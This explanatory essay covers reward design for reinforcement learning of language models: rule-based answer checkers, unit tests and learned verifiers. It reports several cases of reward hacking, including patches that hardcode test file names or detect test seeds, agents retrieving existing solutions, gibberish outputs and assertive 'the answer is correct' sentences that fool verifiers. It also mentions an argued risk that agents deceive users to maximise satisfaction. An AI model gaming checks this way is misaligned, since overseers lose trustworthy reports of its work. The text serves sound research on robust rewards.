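# Learned reward signals for reinforcement learning without hand-written checkers

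## Rewards, checkers and where hand-written checkers stop working

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system attempts a task, and the trainer scores the attempt with a number, called the reward, then updates the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely and low-scoring behaviour less likely. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, use it after a model has learned to predict text, chiefly to improve the model's mathematics, programming and answers to people. The model being trained is called the policy, and one complete attempt at a task is called a rollout.

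A training step starts with a prompt, such as a competition problem. The policy writes a group of rollouts for it, which differ because the policy picks each token (a word or a piece of one) at random according to its own probabilities. A checker reads each rollout and returns a reward, often just 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The update then raises the probability of the rollouts that scored above the group average and lowers it for the rest. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company DeepSeek ran this loop for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions a step and 16 rollouts a question. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The only feedback during training came from fixed rules that checked final answers, ran tests on programs and enforced an output format.

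### One group of eight

DeepSeek's update rule, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), scores each rollout against the others for the same prompt. If the rewards in a group have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, a rollout with reward $r$ gets the advantage

$$A = \frac{r - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Training makes a rollout more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and a larger magnitude produces a stronger change. Older methods train a second network, often about as large as the policy, to estimate the policy's expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead.

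Suppose the policy answers a problem eight times and three answers are right. The mean reward is 3/8, or 0.375. The standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625), or about 0.484, using the formula in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), which divides by the group size. Each right answer gets (1 − 0.375)/0.484, or +1.29, and each wrong one gets −0.77.

Now let the checker reject one of the three right answers, perhaps because the policy wrote 0.5 where the answer key has 1/2. The mean falls to 0.25 and the standard deviation to 0.433. The two right answers that still count get +1.73. The other six get −0.58, and one of those six is correct. The update pushes it down exactly as hard as the five wrong ones. The opposite mistake is just as easy to work out:

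| What the checker does | Rollouts rewarded | Advantage if rewarded | Advantage if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges all eight correctly | 3 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| Rejects one right answer | 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Accepts one wrong answer | 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |

If all eight rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. This happens when the checker cannot read any of the three right answers. Nearly unanimous groups produce the largest individual advantages, a bias that the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes to dividing by the standard deviation. A single success among eight gets an advantage of +2.65, which is useful when the policy has just solved a hard problem for the first time, but much less useful when all eight answers were wrong and the checker accepted one.

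### Verifiable rewards and preference models

*Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for training with a checker that checks each rollout against a reference answer or a test suite. In that paper, the reward is a fixed constant if the rollout passes and zero otherwise.

RLVR replaced the reward model used in reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that earlier method, people compare pairs of answers, the trainer fits a reward model to predict which answer they would prefer, and the model's score drives the same kind of loop. Unlike an answer key, a reward model can score any answer to any prompt. But it needs a great many comparisons, and *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that it tends to reward superficial features such as length and formatting. DeepSeek used no learned reward models for reasoning tasks,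 because it had seen policies exploit them in large-scale training. For general questions it had no rule to apply, so it trained a helpfulness model on 66,000 preference pairs. It used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of its final stage, because longer exposure risked the same exploitation.

### When the reward is wrong

A checker produces a false negative when it fails to reward a correct rollout and a false positive when it rewards an incorrect one. Audits usually report recall, the share of correct answers that the checker accepts, so low recall means many false negatives. They also usually report precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct.

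Training uses a proxy reward, a number that stands in for whether the policy did the intended task, because the trainer cannot compute that directly. An oracle reward is a more trusted score of the same rollouts, from experts or a much stronger model, which the trainer uses only to check the proxy. If the proxy reward rises while the oracle reward stalls or falls, the policy is probably reward hacking, meaning it is raising its score without doing the task any better.

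Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. Across all randomised policies, a proxy that ranks policies differently from the true reward meets this condition only if one of the two rewards is constant, and so useless for training. Leaving terms out of the reward or blurring fine distinctions does not usually help. Almost any proxy is therefore hackable in principle, and what matters in practice is whether training produces a policy that exploits it.

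The same problem can arise when the proxy is hand-written rather than a neural network. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) describes a traffic simulation in which the reward was average speed. The optimal policy used its autonomous cars to block the highway on-ramps. Cars on the ramps stood still, but traffic on the highway moved freely, which raised the average.

### Answer matching rejects right answers

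The most common hand-written checker for mathematics extracts the final answer from a rollout, tidies the text and tests whether it equals the reference. It rarely accepts a wrong answer, but it can reject right answers written in an unexpected form, such as 45° where the key has π/4. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three widely used checkers and found average recall of 0.86, 0.92 and 0.93 on mathematics datasets, but only 0.35 to 0.58 on general science questions.

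In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) looked for the cause of such rejections by rewriting 4,990 reference answers in ways that preserve their mathematical meaning by construction. Any rejection of these rewrites is a false negative, so nobody has to judge whether the answer was right. The audit also included transformations that deliberately changed the meaning, for 43 transformations in total, and collected 307,420 verdicts from four checker configurations. Xin scored each configuration only on the kinds of answer it was built to handle.

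The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the equivalent rewrites. The two lowest rates, 53.8% and 79.9%, came from two settings of the same library, Hugging Face's Math-Verify, which disagreed with each other on 49.9% of pairs. Xin found that whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures in the library's default setting, whereas earlier work had blamed such failures on the difficulty of parsing LaTeX, the notation in which models write mathematics. Adding a full stop or line break to the end of an answer was often enough to make the library reject an answer it had accepted.

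A third configuration, which tries an exact match, then a numerical comparison, then symbolic algebra, failed differently. It crashed or returned no verdict on 12.7% of the equivalent rewrites and judged the rest correctly. But its numerical comparison tolerates a relative error of one part in 10,000, so it accepted every answer that was off by one when the right answer was 10,000 or more (for example, 10,001 for 10,000), and none when the right answer was smaller. An average error rate would hide this pattern, but a policy that rounds large numbers carelessly could be rewarded for it on every attempt.

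Xin's rewrites do not occur in real model output at the rates the audit used, and the audit involved no training runs, so the percentages measure how brittle the checkers are, not how much reward is lost in practice. Most of the whitespace failures look easy to fix, but the science failures are harder to patch one rule at a time. Matching "3 hours" with "180 minutes" requires a unit table, and matching two differently worded explanations of the same mechanism requires comparing their meaning.

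### Unit tests accept wrong programs

For code, the usual checker runs the program on a set of tests. A wrong program passes when none of the tests trigger its faults. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) generated a much larger set of test inputs for HumanEval, a popular set of short programming exercises, and found a substantial amount of wrong code that had passed the original tests.

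Repository-scale tasks have the same problem. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real bug reports from open-source Python projects, each with the human fix (the gold patch) and the project's tests. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked a language model to write patches that pass the tests without solving the problem, then ran each passing patch alongside the gold patch to confirm that they behaved differently. Claude Sonnet 4 produced such a patch for 11 of 49 tasks (22.4%), and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so for 57.8%. One successful patch set the required variables only for the literal file names that appear in the test. The rate depends on the attacker as much as on the tests, and a policy in ordinary training is not instructed to cheat.

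Rajan's second measurement is closer to ordinary training. The developers of the coding model SWE-agent-LM-32B had trained it on thousands of attempts, selected because their patches passed the tests. Rajan ran 873 of these patches alongside the gold fix. For 19.4% of them, the patch and the gold fix gave different results on a case that the bug report describes. A reviewing model judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong fixes that had passed the tests (other model reviews put it between 6.4% and 10.5%). No person labelled the cases, but some are hard to dispute. For example, one patch detected the random seeds that the test used and returned answers from a stored table.

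Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured how much damage sparse tests do by training the same small model twice on 250 short Python exercises, once with the original tests (about three per exercise) and once with a separate set (about 105 per exercise). The sparse tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points. About 48% of the rewards given to code that failed the larger set went to code that was actually wrong, while many of the rest went to code that failed because of quirks in the extra tests. Yet the two models finished within 0.20 points of each other on held-out exercises. The wrong programs were mostly ones the model already wrote before training, and their share did not grow. This is reassuring for models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters trained for 400 steps, but it is much weaker evidence about a large agent with long training and more room to find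 shortcuts.

Code can also pass the tests without being good enough to merge. In *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR estimated that project maintainers would reject about half of the agent-written patches that passed the tests, after adjusting for inconsistency in the maintainers' own decisions.

Tests can also reject correct solutions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the company's o3 model did not reliably solve and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the bug report never mentions, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. OpenAI chose these tasks because a model kept failing them, so the rate does not carry over to the whole benchmark, but the flawed tasks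 would make up about 16% of all 500 even if every other task were sound. OpenAI said in a later audit that the problem probably arises because developers write such tests to confirm one particular change, not to define what any correct solution must do. Adding tests does not reliably fix this, since 61.9% of the repair tests that a language model wrote for Rajan failed on the gold patch itself. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, concludes that whether a checker errs by accepting wrong solutions or rejecting correct ones depends on what it tests and who built it.

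### Tasks with no rule

Other tasks have no clear rule for a checker to apply. A proof in ordinary mathematical prose has no final answer to compare, and one invalid step can make the whole proof fail. A proof assistant such as Lean can check a proof mechanically, but only after someone has translated it into a formal language, and the check covers only the formal statement, which may not capture the original problem. Clinical advice has to be accurate, complete, safe and suited to the patient, and several quite different replies may be equally good. DeepSeek acknowledged that it had no dependable reward for tasks such as essay writing, and relied on human-annotated examples and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning for them.

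*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) argues that an ideal verifier's acceptances must track the truth, that it must take far fewer resources to run than a new attempt takes to produce, and that a policy trained against it must not be able to systematically earn reward for false claims. By the paper's account, only proof kernels, program execution and the rules of games qualify. The audits of unit tests suggest that even this short list overrates program execution, because running a program only establishes what it does on the inputs tested.

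A learned check is plausible in the remaining cases because of the generation-verification gap, the extent to which checking a solution is easier than producing one. *The Future of Facts* (2026) traces the idea to people's ability to recognise things they cannot recall and to computer science's distinction between finding a solution and checking it. The evidence in mathematics is encouraging. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models graded the individual steps of their own solutions to very hard open-ended problems. Each model agreed with human annotators on a larger share of steps than it had got right when writing the solutions.

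Checking an answer is not always easier than producing one. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) points out that a task with many acceptable answers can be easier to do than to grade, since the writer needs only one good answer while the grader must tell good from bad for any answer submitted. *The Future of Facts* cites an experiment on factual questions that found no gap between the two for one model. When a check only approximates quality, as *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) notes for creative work, using it to select answers raises their expected quality but doesn't guarantee that any one of them is good.

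How to build such a check depends mostly on what the trainer has. The trainer may have a reference answer that no matching rule can handle, a list of criteria for a good response, a collection of work graded by experts, only prompts, or only raw text.

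## Whether to write the check by hand or to learn it

A trainer without a suitable checker can write more rules or train a model to do the checking. The best-known argument for training a model starts from an essay that does not mention checkers.

### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods which exploit computation end up far more effective than methods built on human knowledge. Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, thinks this happens because computation keeps getting cheaper. Researchers tend to plan as if they will always have the same amount of it, and on that assumption adding their own knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a system. But soon after a typical project ends, far more computation is available, and the built-in knowledge often makes the system harder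 to scale up. The essay rests on four observations about the field's history:

1. Researchers keep trying to build what they know into their agents.
2. This always helps in the short term, and the researchers find it satisfying.
3. In the long run it stops helping and even holds back progress.
4. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which scales up computation through search and learning.

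Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Massive search beat the world chess champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. About 20 years later, search combined with learning from self-play succeeded at Go. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical models beat systems that encoded knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. In vision, neural networks with very little built-in structure replaced programs written to look for edges and simple solid shapes.

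All of these cases concern how a system does a task. Nobody in them proposed to learn what counts as checkmate. Applying the lesson to checkers therefore takes extra premises, and the full argument looks something like this:

1. Knowledge that people build into an AI system helps at first and later holds it back.
2. Methods that search and learn keep improving as computation grows.
3. A hand-written checker is built-in knowledge of the same sort, so it will hold training back too.
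4. A trainer can learn the check instead, and the learned check will improve with computation.
5. Therefore trainers should learn their checks.

The history gives some support to the first two premises and almost none to the next two. A trainer can accept the whole essay and still write the checker by hand, as DeepSeek did. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the *Nature* version of the DeepSeek-R1 paper, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain that they skipped the usual stage of imitating worked solutions because human examples cap a model's performance and may keep it from finding better ways to reason. They left the reasoning unconstrained and checked the result with fixed rules.

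*Ring-Zero* (2026) reports a similar finding about scale. A model with 104 billion parameters needed a hand-designed reward to make it structure its output and verify its own work. At a trillion parameters, both behaviors appeared without that reward, which the paper calls a bitter lesson. The comparison covers only two models, and the redundant reward was an auxiliary one for how the model worked. The finding is therefore evidence against prescribing a method, but has little bearing on rules that check whether an answer is right.

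### Rewards from consequences

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Sutton and David Silver, who had led the work on the Go program AlphaGo, extend the argument to rewards. They object to what they call human prejudgement, where an expert judges an agent's action before anyone has seen its consequences. They think this limits performance, because the agent can never discover a strategy that the expert fails to appreciate. They prefer grounded rewards, which come from the environment itself. A health assistant might get its reward from the user's resting heart rate and sleep, and a language tutor from exam results.

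People can also supply grounded rewards by reporting the consequences of an action, such as whether a cake they baked tasted good. An expert who approves the recipe after only reading it is prejudging the result.

Whether a reward is grounded is a separate matter from whether it is hand-written, and all four combinations exist:

| | Fixed rule | Learned model |
|---|---|---|
| **Judges the work on sight** | A required format or a banned phrase | A preference model, or a judge that reads an essay |
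| **Measures what happens** | A game result, a unit test, an exam score | A network that weighs heart rate, sleep and steps |

Silver and Sutton's leading example is AlphaProof, which started from about 100,000 formal proofs by people and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a formal proving system, which is a strict hand-written checker. They also quote DeepSeek-R1 with approval, and its reasoning rewards came from fixed rules. They object to reward models that predict people's preferences. So I don't think their essay supports learned judges over rules, at least not judges that imitate human ratings.

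A general assistant also needs some way to decide which signals count, since users want different things. Silver and Sutton sketch one. A neural network takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and outputs a single number as the reward. For a user who wants to get fitter, it might combine heart rate, sleep duration and steps. For one who wants to learn Spanish, it might return exam results. Users also report how satisfied they are, and the trainer adjusts the network accordingly. If $\phi$ stands for the network's parameters, $R_\phi$ for the reward it computes and $U$ for user satisfaction, the scheme amounts to two nested optimisations:

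$$\max_\phi \; U(\pi_\phi), \qquad \text{where } \pi_\phi = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi[R_\phi]$$

The inner optimization finds the policy $\pi_\phi$ that earns the most reward from the grounded signals, and it can run for a long time without human input. The outer optimization changes how the signals determine that reward until users are happier with the resulting policy. Silver and Sutton hope that a small amount of human data could steer a large amount of autonomous learning this way.

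They report no experiment with the nested scheme. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) offers related evidence. In it, the Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's language models, extracted training signals from users' reactions to coding agents and improved results on five internal benchmarks, including a gain of 13.3 percentage points on one of them. That supports learning from user reactions, though not the nested scheme in particular.

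### Verifier's law

The AI researcher Jason Wei approaches the question from the task's side. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, proposes that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and lists five properties that make the difference:

- **Objective truth:** everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- **Speed:** checking a solution takes a few seconds.
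- **Scalability:** many checks can run at once.
- **Low noise:** the verdict tracks the quality of the solution closely.
- **Continuous reward:** the check can rank solutions by quality, beyond pass or fail.

Wei's evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed, and that most of those benchmarks are easy to verify. But Wei notes that benchmarks without the first four properties would be unlikely to become popular, so the sample contains few hard-to-verify tasks. The law is plausible as a rule of thumb, but nobody has measured the proportionality.

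Wei's law applies equally to written and learned checks. For a reply to a patient's question, a learned judge can supply speed, scalability and a graded score. It can't supply objective truth, because it can't resolve disagreements between doctors. It is harder to tell whether the judge's noise is low enough. Wei's wording doesn't mention that a judge's verdicts can track quality well on ordinary answers but badly on the answers a policy learns to write to please the judge.

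Wei also points out that preparation can make a task more verifiable. Checking a competition answer is trivial with an answer key, and a good test suite lets people check code without reading it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' book on reinforcement learning for language models, accordingly recommends making the task checkable by program if possible. A program returns the same score every time with very little computation, and the trainer can work out in advance what it will push the policy towards.

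### Why learning the check is not an easy win

DeepSeek avoided learned rewards for reasoning partly because policies had exploited them. *DeepSeek-R1* gives a second reason: retraining the reward models would have taken a lot of computation and complicated the pipeline. In the one instance of exploitation the paper documents, the reward kept rising while the policy's results on Codeforces, a competitive-programming site, got worse.

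This evidence is weaker than it first appears, because the reward came from the helpfulness model, which DeepSeek had built to predict which reply a user would prefer, not whether a program works. It was also a scalar reward model, which outputs a score without first reasoning about the answer in writing. The episode shows that a policy can exploit a preference model, but a verifier that works through a solution before judging it might be harder to exploit.

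A more basic objection is that Sutton's examples all had an exact standard of success. The rules of chess and Go decide who won, and researchers could score speech and vision systems against transcripts and labelled images. The closest thing to a learned check in Sutton's essay is the value function in Go, which estimates how likely a position is to lead to a win. Self-play could keep correcting those estimates because the rules settled every game. A model that judges essays has no such final result to learn from. Silver and Sutton say that earlier reinforcement learning agents succeeded on closed problems with precisely defined rewards but never progressed to open-ended ones.

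Learning a verifier doesn't remove human knowledge from the check. An earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, compared the answers in DeepSeek's 66,000 preference pairs, but it used criteria that people had written into the prompt: accuracy, helpfulness, relevance, conciseness and, where needed, creativity. The model judged each pair four times, with the order of the answers randomised, and DeepSeek kept only the pairs with a clear average difference. DeepSeek's safety model likewise learned from 106,000 responses labelled according to written guidelines.

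Rogers (2026), in a talk on what she calls the human knowledge loophole in the bitter lesson, argues that this dependence on human knowledge is unavoidable for language. A program can always get more information about a game by playing again, but a language model can't make up the facts that belong in a summary, even though it can generate more examples of what one looks like. Sutton's side of the debate concedes part of this. The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, reported from a lecture by Sutton that language models are both an example of the lesson and a counterexample, since they use massive computation but also depend on human knowledge in their training data. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, restating Sutton's position sympathetically, adds that humans build even the environments for RLVR. By that standard, hand-written and learned checks both fall short, because both depend on human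 knowledge.

Grounded signals can also reward the wrong behaviour. A fitness agent rewarded for steps could urge a user with an injured knee to keep walking. The AI alignment researcher Steven Byrnes argued in a 2025 reply to Silver and Sutton that their proposal leaves this problem unsolved, because a capable agent may deceive or manipulate people to maximise such signals, including reported satisfaction. Silver and Sutton expect misaligned rewards to need correction. They compare this to people adjusting the goals they set for each other when someone games them, and acknowledge that it offers no guarantee. Correction by trial and error also depends on users noticing the fault, which is least likely when the agent has learned to keep them satisfied.

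Unit tests show that measuring consequences does not prevent gaming. After closing off several obvious leaks, the Qwen Team reviewed how its coding agents passed the tests. In 4.32% of rollouts the agent retrieved an existing solution, and 72.34% of those rollouts passed, compared with 59.99% overall. Across three SWE-bench variants, protecting the hand-written tests with a learned model that screens out bad tasks and a monitor for suspicious behaviour cut the rate of hacked passes from 28.57% to 0.56%. The rate of clean passes rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

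### Coverage, ceilings and computation

The case for learned checks usually combines three claims without distinguishing them: that rules cover too few tasks, that rules limit the policy to what humans understand, and that learned checks improve with more computation. Each claim needs different evidence, and some are better supported than others.

The coverage claim is the strongest. DeepSeek excluded mathematical proofs from its reinforcement learning data because their correctness was too hard to determine. Answer matching struggles with many science questions even when they have a reference answer. To test the claim on a new kind of work, a trainer could have engineers write the best checks they can, then compare the checks' verdicts with experts' verdicts on fresh rollouts.

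The boundary between tasks suited to written checks and tasks suited to learned ones may move, because people no longer have to write every rule themselves. *Veritas* (2026) describes a system in which a coding agent writes the checking program. This reduces the work of writing rules but doesn't settle what they should require. In the paper's example, an agent handling a refund must also get confirmation beforehand and report back afterwards, and those duties appear in the company's policy rather than in the task description. The coding agent also has to write the checking program before there are any attempts to test it on.

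Hand-written rules do not generally limit how good a policy can become. The rules of Go did not stop AlphaZero from finding strategies that changed how people play, and a proof checker will accept a proof that no human has thought of. A rule does impose a ceiling when it prescribes the method or encodes one expected solution, as some SWE-bench tests do when they reject any fix with a different function name. An answer key imposes a milder limit, since it cannot reward an answer to a question that nobody has solved. To test whether a rule is holding the policy back, experts could compare rollouts it accepted with rollouts it rejected, without knowing which are which. If they often prefer the rejected ones, it is. The same test applies to learned judges, and a judge that imitates human ratings could easily do worse than a rule.

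The most favourable evidence for the claim about computation comes from Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, a study from Meta. They used a language model that reasons in writing as the reward model, or judge. On mathematics and physics benchmarks, the resulting policies beat those trained with scalar reward models or rule-based verifiers. But a judge trained on the current policy's own answers beat a larger one that they had only prompted. They had also trained the smaller judge with verifiable rewards, so its skill came partly from hand-written checks.

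*Proof-Carrying Cognition* tested learned verifiers by generating many candidate programs and keeping the one with the highest score. Under this selection, a measure of the verifiers' soundness fell from 0.94 to 0.32, while selection with an exact check kept improving the results. The verifiers' soundness rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of labels obtained by running programs. Labels on the current policy's outputs were about ten times as efficient as labels on random ones. The testbeds were deliberately small, but both papers suggest that fresh, trustworthy data matters at least as much as computation.

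A decisive experiment would hold the labels fixed, increase only the judge's size or thinking time, train a policy against each version for equally long, and score the results with an oracle reward. Measuring the judge's agreement with experts on a fixed set of answers would not be enough, because the policy also improves with computation and may find new faults in the judge faster than the judge loses old ones. *The Verification Horizon* concludes that no fixed reward can stay effective as the policy grows more capable. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton now argues that approximations need continual updating because the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator, and a frozen learned judge is one such approximation.

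### Keeping the rule where it is exact

For most trainers, it makes sense to use a hand-written rule wherever it is exact and a learned reward elsewhere. An exact rule accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones across everything the policy is likely to write, including any shortcuts it may learn after a thousand training steps. A rule is worth repairing if it fails only on whitespace, but probably not if it needs a new exception for every subject.

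Trainers can also choose tasks that suit the rule, but this has a drawback. DeepSeek's science questions were all multiple choice, which is trivial to check. When Aggarwal and colleagues removed the options from mathematics and engineering questions whose answers are complex expressions, the score of OpenAI's o3 fell from 69.10 to 62.90, and that of Qwen3-235B fell from 69.33 to 55.58. Some drop is natural, because producing an expression is harder than choosing one. But the models had also been working backwards from the options, a skill that is of little use when no options are given.

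It is often better to split the check between a program and a learned judge. For the refund, a program can confirm that the right amount reached the right account and that the customer agreed beforehand, while the judge checks the report for accuracy and clarity. The judge then makes fewer decisions, so the policy has fewer judging errors to exploit.

DeepSeek used fixed rules to score reasoning problems and reward models to score general requests. For some reasoning problems that the rules could not handle, it had DeepSeek-V3 judge the policy's answer against a reference answer. It used these judgments only to select examples for supervised training, where the policy has far less opportunity to exploit a judge's mistakes than in reinforcement learning.

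## When a reference answer exists: learned comparison and answer probability

DeepSeek kept model-based comparison with a reference answer out of its reinforcement learning loop, but other groups have since used the comparing model's verdicts as rewards. The model takes the question, the reference answer and the policy's final answer, and judges whether the two answers mean the same thing in that context. It doesn't have to solve the problem, so a small model is often enough. A different approach drops the comparing model and measures the probability of the reference answer given the policy's reasoning.

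### Building a verifier that compares answers

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *General-Reasoner*, built such a verifier for questions in physics, chemistry, finance and other subjects. They worked in four steps:

1. **Collect questions.** They started from about 5 million web-crawled instructions, went back to the original pages for human-written answers, and had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro pick out about a million questions with short, checkable answers.
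2. **Sample answers.** Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote eight solutions to each question. Ma and colleagues dropped questions on which all eight failed, since many of those were broken, and questions on which all eight succeeded. About 230,000 remained.
3. **Label the answers.** Gemini 2.0 also supplied the labels saying whether each answer matched the reference.
4. **Fine-tune a small model.** They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which has 1.5 billion parameters, to write out a short comparison and then a verdict of true or false.

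Gemini could compare the answers itself, but calling such a large model on every rollout would cost too much. The small verifier accepts answers that a matching rule would reject, such as 4.9 N·m when the reference is 4.9 J.

The full reward still contains hand-written parts. A rollout with no recognisable final answer gets −0.5. If the verifier accepts an answer of length $\ell$ and the reference has length $\ell^*$, the reward is

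$$r = 1 - 0.05 \times \min(10, |\ell^* - \ell|)$$

This discourages rambling answers, but it also lowers the reward for some wordier answers that the verifier accepts. In one of the paper's examples, the reference is "30.0 torr, 26.3 torr" and the policy gives the same two pressures in a full sentence. The verifier accepts the sentence, but it would earn only 0.5 because it is so much longer than the reference.

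In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to medicine, psychology, economics and education with a 7-billion-parameter verifier trained without extensive labelling in each field. The resulting policies beat much larger open models on free-form questions. Su and colleagues also found that different language models mostly reach the same verdict when they have an expert-written reference. This agreement makes it reasonable to train one model on another's labels, but doesn't prove the labels are right, because models share mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges together provided only about as much information as two independent ones.

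Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *xVerify*, labelled their data more carefully. They collected answers from 19 models on 24 datasets, and GPT-4o labelled each answer twice, under two different prompts. People then checked the harder mathematics problems, every case where the two labels disagreed, and all of the test data. Chen and colleagues also rewrote answers in equivalent forms to teach the verifier, for instance, that 2700 and "two thousand seven hundred" match.

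On the xVerify test set, the smallest xVerify model, with half a billion parameters, was right 96.85% of the time, against 65.91% for the rule-based Math-Verify. Much of this gap comes from multiple-choice and classification questions, which Math-Verify was not built for. On mathematics alone, xVerify was right 94.64% of the time and Math-Verify 86.70%.

### Writing out reasoning or only classifying

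The General-Reasoner verifier writes reasoning before its verdict, while xVerify outputs only the verdict. *Generative Verifiers* (2024) had described both designs, but for judging solutions without a reference. In the verdict-only design, the score is the probability the model gives to "Yes" when asked whether a solution is correct. Having the model write a rationale first improved the selection of correct solutions.

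When a judge has a reference answer, it has less to work out, and the benefit of reasoning first is less clear. When Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4o to reason before judging, its accuracy on unfamiliar datasets fell from 96.18% to 95.92%. On the main test set, reasoning helped slightly, but the cost rose from \$13.09 to \$20.15. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, trained a small verifier both to write an analysis before judging and to classify directly. They chose the classifier because waiting for the written analysis slowed training too much.

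Reasoning should matter most when comparing an answer with the reference takes some mathematics. For example, an answer of $n(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)/24$ matches a reference of $C_n^4$, the number of ways to choose four things from $n$, but a verifier has to expand one of them to confirm the match.

### Consulting the model only after a rule rejects

In mathematics, matching rules almost never accept a wrong answer, so only their rejections need checking. A hybrid verifier applies the rule first and runs a model only on the answers the rule rejects. This saves computation and prevents the model from rejecting easy correct answers by overthinking them. Huang and colleagues found that on one dataset, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, accepted only 78% of the correct answers when used alone. The rule alone accepted 95%, and the two together accepted about 98%.

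In the earlier group of eight rollouts, where the rule accepts two of the three right answers, the model would score the other six. It could reward the right answer that the rule missed, but it could also reward one of the five wrong answers. A policy can always have an answer scored by the model by writing something that the rule rejects, so the rule's high precision doesn't protect the hybrid from the model's mistakes.

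Huang and colleagues tested the verifiers on fixed answers and then in training. For the fixed test, they took 1,000 questions from each of four mathematics datasets, generated 8,000 answers with several models, and had GPT-4o label them against the references. Two people labelled a further 1,000 examples as a check, and GPT-4o's labels closely matched theirs (a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers then scored each verifier on the answers that Math-Verify had rejected, since those are the ones a hybrid would send to it.

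They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using eight rollouts for each of 1,024 prompts per step. Before training, the model averaged 41.0% on six mathematics benchmarks. The table gives each run's best average, next to the verifier's precision and recall on the fixed test.

| Model consulted after the rule | Precision | Recall | Policy's best average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 55.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, unmodified | 0.68 | 0.49 | 57.3 |
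| The same model, fine-tuned to verify | 0.73 | 0.62 | 55.6 |
| General-Reasoner's verifier | 0.90 | 0.86 | 57.0 |

Using the unmodified model alongside the rule added 2.3 points and increased training time by 25.7%. Training longer with the rule alone did not match that gain. On general science questions, where Math-Verify recognises only 47% of right answers, adding General-Reasoner's verifier raised the score by 3.6 points.

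But the verifier's accuracy on fixed answers poorly predicted how good the trained policy would be. The unmodified model rejected half of the right answers, and about a third of the answers it accepted were wrong. The policy trained with it was still as good as the one trained with General-Reasoner's far more accurate verifier. The 0.3-point difference between them could easily be chance, because each row is a single run.

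### How the fine-tuned verifier failed

Huang and colleagues made the fine-tuned verifier by sampling judgments from the small reasoning model and training that model on about 20,000 that agreed with GPT-4o. Its precision and recall both rose. Reinforcement learning with this verifier showed no visible problem for about 450 steps. Then the training reward surged, but the oracle reward, which came from GPT-4o re-scoring the policy's answers at each checkpoint, did not, and it later fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or a long run of gibberish, which the verifier accepted.

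The 55.6 in the table is the score of the run's best checkpoint, so it does not reflect the later collapse. The damage was clearer in other results. On a second mathematics dataset, the policy's best average was 55.5, compared to 58.7 with the rule alone. On graduate-level science questions, it scored 35.9, slightly below its 36.4 before any training.

The two rewards probably diverged because the verifier had learned to compare ordinary attempts with reference answers and then received text unlike its training examples. Different standards do not explain the divergence, since GPT-4o supplied both the fine-tuning labels and the oracle reward. A test set of ordinary attempts would not reveal the verifier's weakness on unfamiliar text. This weakness is common, and some judges give credit even to an empty answer.

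Huang and colleagues tested the verifiers with 13 kinds of nonsense or manipulative answers, and the attacks worked on most of the verifiers that write reasoning. Fine-tuning made their own verifier more vulnerable to attack. An opening sentence asserting that the answer is correct worked 35.0% of the time after fine-tuning, up from 21.7% before. The main attacks almost never worked on xVerify.

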